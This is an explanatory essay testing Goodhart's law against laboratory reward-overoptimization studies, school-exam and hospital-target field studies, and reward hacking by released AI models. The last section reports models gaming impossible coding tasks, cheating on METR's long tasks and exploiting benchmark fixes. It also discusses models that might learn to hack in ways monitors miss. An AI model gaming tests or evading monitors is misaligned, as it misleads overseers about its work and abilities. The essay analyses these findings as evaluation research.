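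The best-of-n formula expands to αd − βd², which has slope α − 2βd. The gold score therefore peaks at d = α/2β, with a height of α²/4β, and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. If, for example, α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5 (d² = 6.25 nats), which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence, in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
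| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.249 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.250 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

With these numbers, choosing from too many answers does little harm. Using 60,000 answers instead of 1,400 would lose 7% of the improvement, and losing all of it would take about 200 billion.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at e (about 2.7) times that distance, so it falls more gently after the peak. Gao and colleagues say the formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

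Gao and colleagues tested one of these curves on new data. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the gold scores well. The formula could have failed this test, and a formula for a school bonus could fail the same kind of test, if anybody could run one. Gao and colleagues did not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

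The fall also shows that independent bell-curve noise can't be the whole difference between proxy and goal, since selecting on a proxy with only that noise would keep raising the goal. Gao and colleagues therefore think that optimization produced answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better in its training data, for instance, it might keep rewarding length after extra length stopped helping. They acknowledge that another kind of noise, such as the heavy-tailed noise in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems, is also possible.

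Two of their other findings are relevant to forecasting failure. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their turning points came later. But a language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, which is some evidence against the idea that a more capable optimizer always makes a proxy fail sooner. This evidence is limited because they compared only two sizes and thought neither model could manipulate the reward model on purpose.

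The divergence, in nats, at which the true objective begins to fall applies only to the optimization method used to measure it. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n selection to achieve the same gain, and a model can also change in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the true score. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarization it could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective declined. That figure does not show that a best-of-n system will fail beyond 10 nats.

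### How often the goal doesn't fall

Gao and colleagues studied one kind of system in depth, so their work doesn't show how common the fall is. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated a large number of small decision problems to count how often it occurs. In some, an agent crosses a grid of squares, and one version of the grid has a cliff along the bottom edge. In others, the agent moves through a tree of choices or among states with randomly drawn connections.

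For each problem, they drew two reward functions at random, each assigning points for reaching each state. They used one as the true reward and made ten proxies by mixing the two in different proportions, from nearly all true reward to nearly all of the unrelated one. They then trained an agent on each proxy at increasing pressure, from acting at random to very nearly the best possible strategy for that proxy, and recorded the true reward throughout.

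Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, an effect they call "common (albeit not universal)". Small falls were much more frequent than large ones.

These cases are unusually good evidence against the reply that the proxy would have failed under more pressure, because there was almost no more pressure to apply. Even if one proxy in ten was identical to the true reward, as it would be if the mixture started at zero, the true reward held up for more than three quarters of the imperfect proxies. The claim that any imperfect proxy fails if pushed far enough is therefore false for most of these problems.

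The 19.3% figure depends on the problems Karwowski and colleagues chose, so it isn't an estimate for real training runs. Some of the problems had as few as two states, which leaves an agent little to get wrong. But when they varied the number of states alone, larger problems didn't produce noticeably bigger falls.

They can also explain why some proxies fail and others don't. Suppose a walker wants to get as far as possible on a bearing 20° west of north, but his faulty compass points him 20° east of north. At first he does fairly well, since both bearings are mostly north. Then he reaches a wall that runs from east to west. His compass bearing is still partly east, so he follows the wall east, which undoes some of his progress. If his true bearing were 10° east of north, following the wall would help him, even though the compass would still be wrong. In their model, the agent's possible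 strategies form a shape with flat sides, which act as the walls. The true reward falls only if the angle between the true reward and the proxy is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line pointing straight at the wall. As the agent continues, the proxy points more directly at each new wall, so the risk of a fall grows.

This means researchers who know the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward can stop optimizing before any true reward within that angle could start falling. When Karwowski and colleagues tried this rule, it prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of problem, because it often stopped agents that would have kept improving.

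### Newer models and training methods

Most later experiments with language models find the same rise and fall. Some newer systems replace the reward model with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that another model checks one by one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes such a system for medical questions. Its gold score on a harder, unfamiliar test peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps, then averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy rose to 72%. The gold score of a system for science questions fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. In the medical case, the proxy mainly became less informative, since it showed a large improvement that hadn't happened. In the science case, performance on the goal itself also got much worse.

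Similar curves appear in methods that adjust a language model directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's choices between answers as the gold standard. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the curves well, but a quadratic in d, like the best-of-n formula, had a similar error. *RePO* (2025) also fitted the reinforcement learning formula to a newer method of this type, though with a different measure of pressure.

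A judge that is more accurate on existing answers doesn't necessarily delay the fall in gold rating. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, with other language models as judges. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing between two stories, and others gave only an answer. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a larger gold judge on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons the answer-only judges produced writers with a higher peak gold rating. One writer trained by a reasoning judge fell from a rating of 803 to 501, below the 542 of a writer whose judge had received no special training.

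As with the two proxies with different tails, accuracy in ordinary cases poorly predicted what happened under heavy optimization. Raychev and colleagues caution that the two types of judge differed in training as well as in whether they reasoned, and that a limited repeat with a different judge was inconclusive.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, come closer to a usable forecast. They repeated Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, varying the number of labelled comparisons, M, used to train the reward model. The highest gold score they could reach, choosing from up to 8,192 answers, grew in proportion to √(log M), plus a constant. More data therefore helps slowly, since increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from about 2.5 to 3.6. The safe amount of pressure should also grow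 roughly with log M, and a company knows M before training begins. But the formula describes only the height of the peak, and would fit equally well whether the gold score then fell or stayed level.

Researchers have also tried to prevent the fall by training in several rounds, collecting new comparisons and training a new reward model each time. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing a run into k rounds should raise the final gold score by βd log k if α and β stay the same. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single run to d = 4 gives a gold score of about 1.2, while four rounds of d = 1 give 4. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried four rounds, with several ways of reusing earlier data and reward models. Retraining reduced the fall, and keeping all the earlier comparisons worked best. But for most methods the gains shrank after the third round,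 and a small amount of overoptimization remained with every method, including averaging the reward models from all the rounds and using the lowest score any of them gave.

In other experiments, the true score didn't fall under some conditions. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the usual rise and fall with ordinary best-of-n selection, but the true score kept improving as n grew when the researchers subtracted a penalty from the proxy score of any answer that looked unlike typical answers. This is close to the comparison that the offsetting-forces reply requires, because researchers can switch the penalty on and off separately. The result supports the idea that unfamiliar answers cause the fall, and the penalized score is an example of an imperfect proxy that didn't fail in the tested range.

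*Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) reports steady gains when a strong judge chooses from one to eight answers. This is much weaker evidence against the law, because choosing from eight answers applies only 1.2 nats of optimization pressure, compared with 6 to 10 nats in Gao and colleagues' extended test. In the same research, a weaker judge picked wrong answers more often as the number of answers rose from 16 to 64.

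Selecting overrated options doesn't necessarily make results worse. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies robots that generate several possible actions and choose the one with the best predicted score. As the number of actions grew, the robots increasingly chose ones whose scores were too optimistic. This is an example of the regressional mechanism, but it doesn't show that the robots' actual performance declined.

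These results don't fit the strongest descriptions of the effect. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the rise and fall "remarkably consistent" across training methods and model sizes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls over-optimization "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because the reward comes from a learned model. "Consistent" is fair for language models trained on learned rewards without special precautions. "Unavoidable" is too strong if it means the true score must fall in practice, since developers can stop before the turning point or penalize unfamiliar answers.

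### The gold model is also a proxy

None of these experiments with language models measured what people wanted from the answers. For the riddle, the gold model scored "A sponge" 0.48 but scored an answer about potholes 0.55, and the reward model chose the potholes answer once it had 30,000 answers to pick from. Most people would say the gold model was wrong.

Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. Human judges can also be mistaken about what they want, and a gold model adds its own errors to theirs. If the gold model and the reward model make the same mistakes, such as overrating long answers, the gold score could keep rising after people began to find the answers worse. The gold score could also fall while people still thought the answers were improving, because the gold model may be unreliable on the unusual answers that heavy optimization produces. Raychev and colleagues'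 gold judge agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but they point out that this doesn't establish how well it judges stories from a trained model.

Researchers can reduce the problem with a stronger reference. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of three leading models from different companies and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed that it was. The paper still describes the panel as "not ground truth", although its members agreed with human graders about as often as human graders agree with each other.

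Possible disagreement between the gold model and people matters less for testing Goodhart's law than for applying it. Within the experiment, the gold score is the goal by definition, so the claim that any imperfect proxy will eventually damage its goal should apply to it. A run in which the gold score never falls is therefore a counterexample, even if people would score the answers differently. Concluding that people would have liked the answers requires showing that they agree with the gold model about them.

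### When "not far enough" is a fair reply

If the researchers in the worked example had stopped at 1,000 answers, they would have seen the gold score rise throughout, reaching 1.249, and might have reported a target that worked. A defender of the law who had fitted the curve could reply that the gold score would peak at about 1,400 answers and fall to 1.16 by 60,000. That reply is fair because it gives specific figures, which the researchers can check by generating more answers.

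The best-of-n formula turns downwards for every positive β, so it will forecast a fall even for a gold score that merely levels off. Aouad and colleagues' theory, for example, caps the possible gain without requiring a later fall. Before relying on the forecast, a defender should also fit a curve that flattens and check which one better predicts results not used to fit either. The choice of formula also affects forecasts beyond the peak. If a quadratic curve and a logarithmic one both peak at d = 3, the quadratic returns to its starting level at 36 nats and the logarithmic one at about 67.

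A correct forecast can also make no practical difference. If β were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the peak would come at 100 nats, and a best-of-n system would have to choose from about 10⁴⁴ answers to reach it. A company using the system could ignore the peak, but it might matter if the company switched to reinforcement learning, which can optimize much further.

The reply is empty when the defender gives no figure, or gives a new one each time the goal keeps rising. It is also empty for most of Karwowski and colleagues' problems, where the agents had almost reached the highest possible proxy score. In the experiment that penalized unfamiliar answers, the defender can't reuse the turning point from ordinary best-of-n selection, because the penalty changes the proxy. A new estimate would have to come from the penalized scores, and they provide no basis for one if they show no sign of levelling off.

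Supporters of a target can misuse the same reply. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways the true reward can change as optimization pressure increases: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. A manager whose target is doing harm could always claim that the fall will reverse under more pressure. He should say at what level of pressure he expects the turning point, just as a defender of Goodhart's law should.

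## Field studies that measure the goal separately from the target

In the laboratory, researchers choose the goal and can score every answer against it. To find out whether a target helped a school or hospital, they need an independent measure of the goal, and for most targets nobody has collected one. Researchers have found such measures for state exams in Texas and waiting times in English emergency departments. The Texas exam scores rose far more than pupils' learning seems to have, while the English target seems to have saved lives despite a lot of gaming.

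### What makes a field study a test

Suppose a school district starts paying teachers for exam results and scores rise by ten marks. To find out whether pupils learned more, researchers can set a second exam that doesn't affect teachers' pay. If marks on that exam rise by four, the researchers still need a comparison group, because similar districts without bonuses may have gained four marks too. Pupils may try less hard on an exam that doesn't count, but if their effort on it is the same every year, the yearly change in marks is still accurate.

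Researchers should also name the side effects they expect before they look for them. If they check 20 outcomes afterwards at the usual 5% threshold, on average one will seem to have changed even if the bonus did nothing. A critic who says in advance that schools will cut history lessons, or keep weak pupils away on exam day, can be shown to be wrong. Specialists in testing have sometimes left the study of side effects to others. The chapter on accountability in *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook for the field, describes a two-stage approach in which these specialists check what a score shows about a pupil, and whoever attaches rewards to the score has to justify that use.

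### Rewarded and unrewarded tests in Kentucky and Texas

In the 1990s Kentucky tied rewards and sanctions for schools to a state test called KIRIS. White (1997) reported in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* that by 1997 scores had risen in every subject in the state's elementary, middle and high schools. But when Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) asked teachers about the first gains in their own schools for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, the teachers gave much more credit to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge. A report to the state's legislators then recommended a change that would delay teachers' bonuses by at least two years. According to Education Week (1998), its writers were "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" without the change.

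In *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, published by the American research institute RAND, Koretz and Barron went on to study how much of the Kentucky gain was real. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), also at RAND, cite the study as part of a growing body of evidence that high-stakes testing can distort scores. Their *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* made the same kind of comparison in Texas.

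Gains on the Texas state test, TAAS, were so large that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the test to graduate, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Klein and colleagues compared the TAAS gains with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test given to samples of pupils across the United States. NAEP gives no results for individual pupils or schools, so Texas teachers had nothing to gain by coaching for it. The researchers expressed each gain as an effect size, the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation of scores. For comparison, putting pupils in small classes in Tennessee raised third-grade reading scores by about 0.25 standard deviations.

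Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores for white pupils in Texas rose by 0.31 on TAAS but only 0.13 on NAEP, the independent test. Black and Hispanic pupils made larger gains on TAAS, up to 0.49, but pupils of colour as a group gained only 0.15 on NAEP. White fourth graders nationally gained about 0.05 on NAEP, so white pupils in Texas gained only about 0.08 more than white pupils nationally. That difference may not measure the effect of the rewards, because several other states had also attached rewards to their tests.

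Texas did better in fourth-grade mathematics, where NAEP scores rose by between 0.25 and 0.43, depending on the group. That was well above the national gain, though TAAS scores rose much more. The target may have both inflated its measure and helped pupils learn. But these NAEP gains cover 1992 to 1996, and Texas didn't fully introduce the testing programme until 1994, so the target can't explain all of the improvement.

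The rewarded state test, TAAS, was also misleading about the size of the gap between black and white pupils and whether it was growing. On TAAS, the gap was shrinking quickly, and by 1998 it was about half the gap on NAEP. The NAEP gap was a full standard deviation in fourth-grade reading and had grown slightly.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the pupils took TAAS in 1997. Schools that did well on one of these three tests generally did well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. The correlation between a school's average in TAAS mathematics and its average on the other mathematics test was 0.02, compared with 0.46 among individual pupils. TAAS could therefore tell stronger pupils from weaker ones but apparently not stronger schools from weaker ones, although the state was judging schools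 by it. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalize from this result, and with only 20 schools, a true correlation as high as about 0.45 could easily produce a figure near zero.

They don't know why the two tests diverged. Texas published its questions each year and set similar ones the next, so narrow coaching is a plausible explanation. The tests may also cover different skills, in which case some of the extra TAAS gain could be real learning that NAEP didn't measure.

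The evidence supports only one of the two meanings of "ceases to be a good measure". The state test became a much worse guide to how far pupils had improved. But NAEP scores in Texas went up, so there is no sign that the target lowered achievement in reading or mathematics. It may have harmed other subjects, since Texas teachers reported spending especially large amounts of class time on test preparation, and these comparisons don't cover any subject that lost class time as a result.

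### The four-hour target in English emergency departments

In 2000 the British government promised to cut waiting times in the National Health Service (NHS). From December 2004, English emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the figure to 95% in November 2010. Gwyn Bevan, Christopher Hood and other researchers discussed undesirable ways managers might respond to such targets. Signs of this behaviour had appeared before December 2004.

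In March 2003 the Department of Health measured A&E waits during a single week, which it had announced beforehand. The share of patients dealt with within four hours rose from 81% before that week to 93% during it. Academics quoted in a news report, *A&E wait figures 'being fiddled'*, calculated that hospitals would have to see and clear patients within an hour to meet the target, compared with just under two hours before. They didn't doubt that waits had fallen, but they thought this speed was impossible, and suspected hospitals of discharging patients at the four-hour mark and readmitting them at once, or of moving them to observation units where the clock no longer ran.

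Some doctors feared that the target was hurting patients. In a survey reported in Public Finance's *Bed cuts threatening A&E targets* (2007), 58% of respondents said hospitals might discharge patients before staff had properly assessed or stabilized them. Straight Statistics' *Happy Hour in the A&E* reports that the Healthcare Commission, the official inspector, found a more serious problem at the Mid Staffordshire NHS hospital trust, where pressure from managers not to breach the target diverted doctors from seriously ill patients to people with minor problems who had been waiting longer.

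The survey recorded what doctors thought might happen, and Mid Staffordshire was one trust. Kelman and Friedman's *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* covered all 155 trusts in England and looked for harmful side effects that people had already predicted. Waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and the study found no evidence of any of those side effects.

Neither finding shows whether patients were healthier. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used deaths as the independent measure. Their difficulty was the comparison. The target covered every public hospital in England, and there were no systematic records of emergency waits from before it. (For planned operations there was a natural comparison, since Scotland had the same kind of health service without the English target regime, and long waits fell in England relative to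 Scotland. But waiting time was the target there, so its fall doesn't show that patients were healthier.)

Gruber and colleagues instead used the distribution of waiting times in 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013, in which far more patients left just before four hours than just after. They assumed that the target affected only waits between 180 and 400 minutes, and fitted a smooth curve to the other waits to estimate when patients would have left without the target. By this estimate, the target shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes on average. Patients who left before four hours but would otherwise have stayed beyond it left an average of 59 minutes earlier.

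Gruber and colleagues then estimated the effect on deaths. Patients who wait longer tend to be more serious cases, so moving some of them to before the four-hour mark changes the mix of patients there, even if nobody's health changes. They therefore calculated what the death rate would have been if the target had changed only the mix. The actual death rate within 30 days was 14% lower. By the end of a year the reduction had shrunk to 3%.

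Hospitals also distorted medical decisions to achieve this. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients, and government payments for inpatient care rose by about 5%. The extra patients received so little treatment on the wards that Gruber and colleagues think many of the admissions were placeholders to stop the clock. Kelman and Friedman's finding of no distortion therefore doesn't hold for the later years, or at least not for every kind of distortion.

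The 14% figure depends on the assumption that hospitals didn't favour healthier patients when they chose which of the slower ones to hurry. If they did, the target would look better than it was. Gruber and colleagues compared characteristics that a hospital can't alter, such as age, and found little difference between the patients who were hurried and those who weren't. This is reassuring, but doctors could still have chosen healthier patients based on things that aren't in the records.

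They also looked for the behaviour that the inspectors had criticized at Mid Staffordshire. When many patients were close to the four-hour target, new arrivals who were likely to need more than three hours waited longer, which suggests that doctors had turned to the patients about to breach the target. New arrivals with simpler problems did not wait longer. Many of the delayed patients belong to the group whose deaths the study counts, so the 14% reduction should already include much of the harm to them.

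The estimate also omits the benefits and costs of the extra staff and new computer systems that the policy brought in, because it compares hospitals that have a four-hour limit with the same hospitals, staff and software without one. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye reported the same main figures in the 2023 journal version and have posted files so that others can check the analysis.

### Which replies can the hospital data check?

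A defender of Goodhart's law who accepts that the death rate was lower can still give any of the usual replies, some of which can be tested against the records.

The not-a-proxy reply would be that the government wanted shorter waits and got them, so there was no proxy. This is a reasonable reading of its promise in 2000. But a defender of the law who gives this reply can't also use Mid Staffordshire as an example of the law. If short waits were the goal, neglecting the seriously ill to achieve them was a harm caused by pursuing the goal, not a failure of the measure. If the goal was health, waiting time was a proxy, and the death rate is a measure of health that carried no fines under the target. We can't tell from the records which goal the government had, but waiting times and the death rate both improved.

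A defender might also exclude waiting time because shorter waits cause better health, and there is some evidence that they do. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports that among more than 5 million patients in England between 2016 and 2018, there was one extra death for every 82 people who waited six to eight hours for admission. Gruber and colleagues found that the target reduced deaths most among the groups whose waits it shortened most, not among those whose chance of admission it raised most. They acknowledge on VoxEU that this comparison doesn't prove causation. Even if shorter waits do improve health, the benefit wasn't obvious enough beforehand to justify the exclusion, since many people expected the pressure to make care worse, as the doctors' survey shows.

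A defender of Goodhart's law who replies that the pressure was too weak can't point to low stakes. In 2011–12 a hospital that missed the weekly target paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, while its average income was $140 per patient. Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. A defender could still predict that more pressure would have caused deaths, and data from other years could test this. The required share of patients was 98% until late 2010, and the fine fell to about $170 in 2015. If pressure in 2011 was already close to the point where more of it would reduce the number of lives saved, the target should have saved fewer lives before the share was lowered and perhaps more after the fine was. Testing this would take new work, because Gruber and colleagues' data cover only a period in which neither the share nor the fine changed, and hospital records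 from before 2011 are less complete.

The offsetting-forces reply is probably true but hard to test. Doctors care whether their patients live, and Gruber and colleagues point out that hospitals will always treat a knife wound immediately, whatever the target. But they didn't measure doctors' concern for patients separately. To test the reply, a defender would have to identify hospitals with weak clinical oversight before seeing their death rates, then predict that the target saved fewer lives there.

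A critic who gives the wrong-goal reply might say the real goal was value for money. That critic can cite the 5% rise in payments, though Gruber and colleagues judge the lives saved to be worth the cost. It is harder to make the case if the real goal was good care in general. In *Performing or not performing*, a consultant physician complains that the only outcome anyone valued was getting the patient out of the department within four hours. But the death rate is evidence about one important part of care, so the critic would have to name another part that got worse and a way to measure it.

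Gaming doesn't cancel the benefit either, because a target can raise both the goal and the discrepancy in the equation M = G + ξ. For white fourth graders in Texas, 0.13 of the reading gain appeared on NAEP and 0.18 did not. John and colleagues count even a partial divergence as proxy failure, so by their definition both the Texas exam and the four-hour target failed. A minister deciding whether to abolish the four-hour target would care more about its effect on deaths than about that classification.

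### Why these studies can't show how often targets fail

Two American exams and one hospital target are too few to estimate a failure rate, and nobody chose them at random. Klein and colleagues studied Texas because they had noticed something odd about its scores, and the state was already famous for its large gains. Researchers who investigate the most surprising gains will tend to find more inflation than usual. The English result may not be typical of hospitals either, since a similar six-hour target in New Zealand led to widespread gaming in at least four health districts.

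A larger collection of stories wouldn't solve the problem. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, writes that measurement has led to improvements in medicine, public safety and education, and that "highly publicized failures" came partly as a result of that success. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 targets fail, and that writers describe half of the failures but only one in 50 of the successes. Readers will find 50 stories of failure and 18 of success, and may conclude that about three quarters of targets fail. They would find the same numbers of stories if 500 targets had failed and writers had described a tenth of the failures and about one in 28 of the successes. Readers can't estimate the failure rate from the stories without knowing what share of failures and what share of successes were written about.

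The alternative is to study every target of one kind, whatever its results. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) comes close to this for American state tests. It compares state and NAEP trends in reading and mathematics for all 50 states and Washington DC between 2009 and 2024, wherever the state had kept its test comparable and the data were good enough. Across the 628 pairs of two-year trends outside the pandemic years, state scores rose faster than NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years, roughly half of what earlier studies of selected states had found. The excess for white fourth-grade readers in Texas works out at 0.09 every two years. Between 2011 and 2013 there was no average excess.

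If the differences between the two trends follow a bell curve, their estimates since 2015 imply that state scores rose no faster than NAEP scores in roughly a quarter of cases. This share falls to about a tenth if state scores contain as much hidden error as Reardon and colleagues allow for in their most cautious calculation.

This rate measures divergence and doesn't show how often the tests did harm. Part of the gap could be progress in material that states teach but NAEP doesn't cover. Every state also attached some stakes to its test, so there is no comparison group to show what pupils would have learned without them.

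## Reward hacking and benchmark failures in trained AI systems

Observations of released AI models are less controlled than the laboratory experiments, because companies rarely publish how strongly they optimized a model and don't release a comparison version trained without the reward. The observations are still useful, because most arguments about AI are about released models, and because developers and outside testers sometimes measure the goal separately from the score.

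Two kinds of score act as targets. In training, a model earns reward for results that a program can check, such as code that passes a set of tests. After training, companies compete on *benchmarks*, shared sets of problems with agreed scoring. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on either without doing what the score was supposed to reward, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

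### How often released models game their tests

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests for reward hacking with coding tasks that are impossible to solve because of a bug, a missing component or an impossible constraint. An honest model reports the problem. Since no model can reach the goal, any score on such a task comes entirely from the gap between the measure and the goal. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives the share of these tasks that each of four models gamed, as judged by an automatic classifier. Two secondary accounts, *Reward Hacking* and All Things How, repeat Anthropic's figures for three later models.

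| Model | Share of impossible coding tasks gamed | Share gamed when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 78% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

The rate without instructions fell a lot after Sonnet 3.7 and has fallen only slightly since, while the rate with instructions has gone up and down. Small differences between the later models may be due to chance. The figures for the last three are all multiples of 2.5%, so if each comes from 40 attempts, the gap between 45% and 37.5% is three attempts. The 2026 tasks may also differ from the 2025 ones.

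Anthropic originally published 2025 figures of 5% for Opus 4 and 10% for Sonnet 4 in the right-hand column, which made Opus 4 look better behaved. The corrected figures reverse the order, and Anthropic (2025) recorded the change in the original document's changelog.

Anthropic also tested the models on difficult coding problems that do have honest solutions. Its classifier detected gaming on 44% of the problems for Sonnet 3.7 and 4% for Sonnet 4, while hidden tests gave rates of 23% and 12%. The improvement was about elevenfold by the classifier and twofold by the hidden tests.

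Rates in ordinary use are far lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's monitored responses inside the company. Rates on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research questions, fall in between. *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 reached answers by an unintended route in 0.24% of cases as a single agent and 0.87% with several agents. These rates are compatible with the 45%, because Anthropic built the impossible tasks so that gaming would be the only way to pass. Quoting a rate without its denominator can make the same family of models look dangerous or nearly harmless.

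An outside measurement suggests the opposite trend. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, ran models on a benchmark called SWE-bench Multilingual both normally and under a strict set-up that removed access to known fixes. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91.2% normally and 82.0% under the strict set-up. Cursor found that such gaps were much larger in newer models than in older ones, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Cursor competes with the makers of these models, but its finding is more believable because its own model had the largest gap on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

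Reward hacking fell on Anthropic's tests after Sonnet 3.7 but rose on Cursor's. Both results could be right, because a newer model may be more likely to admit that it can't do an impossible task and also be better at finding an existing answer.

A defender of Goodhart's law can explain either trend by saying that a rise in hacking shows the pressure and a fall shows that the company's safeguards offset it. Here, at least one safeguard can be turned on and off to measure its effect. Telling Opus 4.7 not to game the tests cut its hacking rate from 45% to 12.5%, which is good evidence that instructions can reduce hacking, but not that training caused the 45% rate. For that, a developer would have to publish the same model's rate before and after training on automatically checked tasks, and ideally at several points in between.

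### Three time horizons for one model

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can manage. Its *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and gave three answers:

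| How METR scored detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same software.

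The scoring rule matters so much because cheating affects the long tasks, which are the most informative. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on six and fails one. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 90% if it counts as success, and 75% (three of the remaining four) if the testers discard those attempts. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two. Discarding the attempts also leaves very little data. The upper end of METR's middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could place the horizon between 75 and 350 minutes.

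The problem seems to have grown quickly. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, which its site labels as AI-generated, gives 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4 under the standard rule and 13 hours with the exploits counted. If those figures are right, counting the exploits multiplied the result by about 2.3 for GPT-5.4 and by at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR fixed its standard rule beforehand, so it can't be accused of choosing 11.3 hours to suit a conclusion. But it doesn't regard any of the three estimates as robust. The standard rule may understate ability because it gives no credit to a model that cheats on a task it could have solved honestly, while counting cheating as success overstates ability. Fixing the rule in advance prevents redefinition after the fact, but it doesn't make a measure informative again once cheating has damaged it.

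This is a clear case of a measure losing information, but there is no sign of harm to the goal of knowing what the model can do. METR instead judged from the long-term trend, and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far beyond its rivals. Those scores might have the same problem. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

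It is less clear whether this case supports Goodhart's law. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained the model to do well on METR's tasks, but the law still applies if training on similar automatically scored tasks taught the model to cheat, which is plausible. METR attributes the rate partly to the model's own tendencies and partly to the wording of its prompts and instructions. Someone could also give the wrong-goal reply, that finding a way round the rules is a skill and the real goal was to measure skill of every kind, so "over 270 hours" is correct. METR's definition of cheating rules that out, because its stated goal is solving tasks within the rules.

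### When less cheating would be worse news

METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something more serious. METR says it "could become more concerned" if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

This claim seems impossible to disprove, since it treats more cheating as bad and less cheating as possibly worse, but there is a reasonable argument behind it. A company that publishes its model's hacking rate has an incentive to lower it, so the rate is itself a measure that has become a target. If the company trained the model against whatever its monitors flagged, the model could learn to stop hacking or learn to hack in ways that the monitors miss, and the published rate would fall either way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports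 that the model tends to reason about how its work will be graded, which makes the second possibility worth taking seriously, although Anthropic found that this had only modest effects on behaviour.

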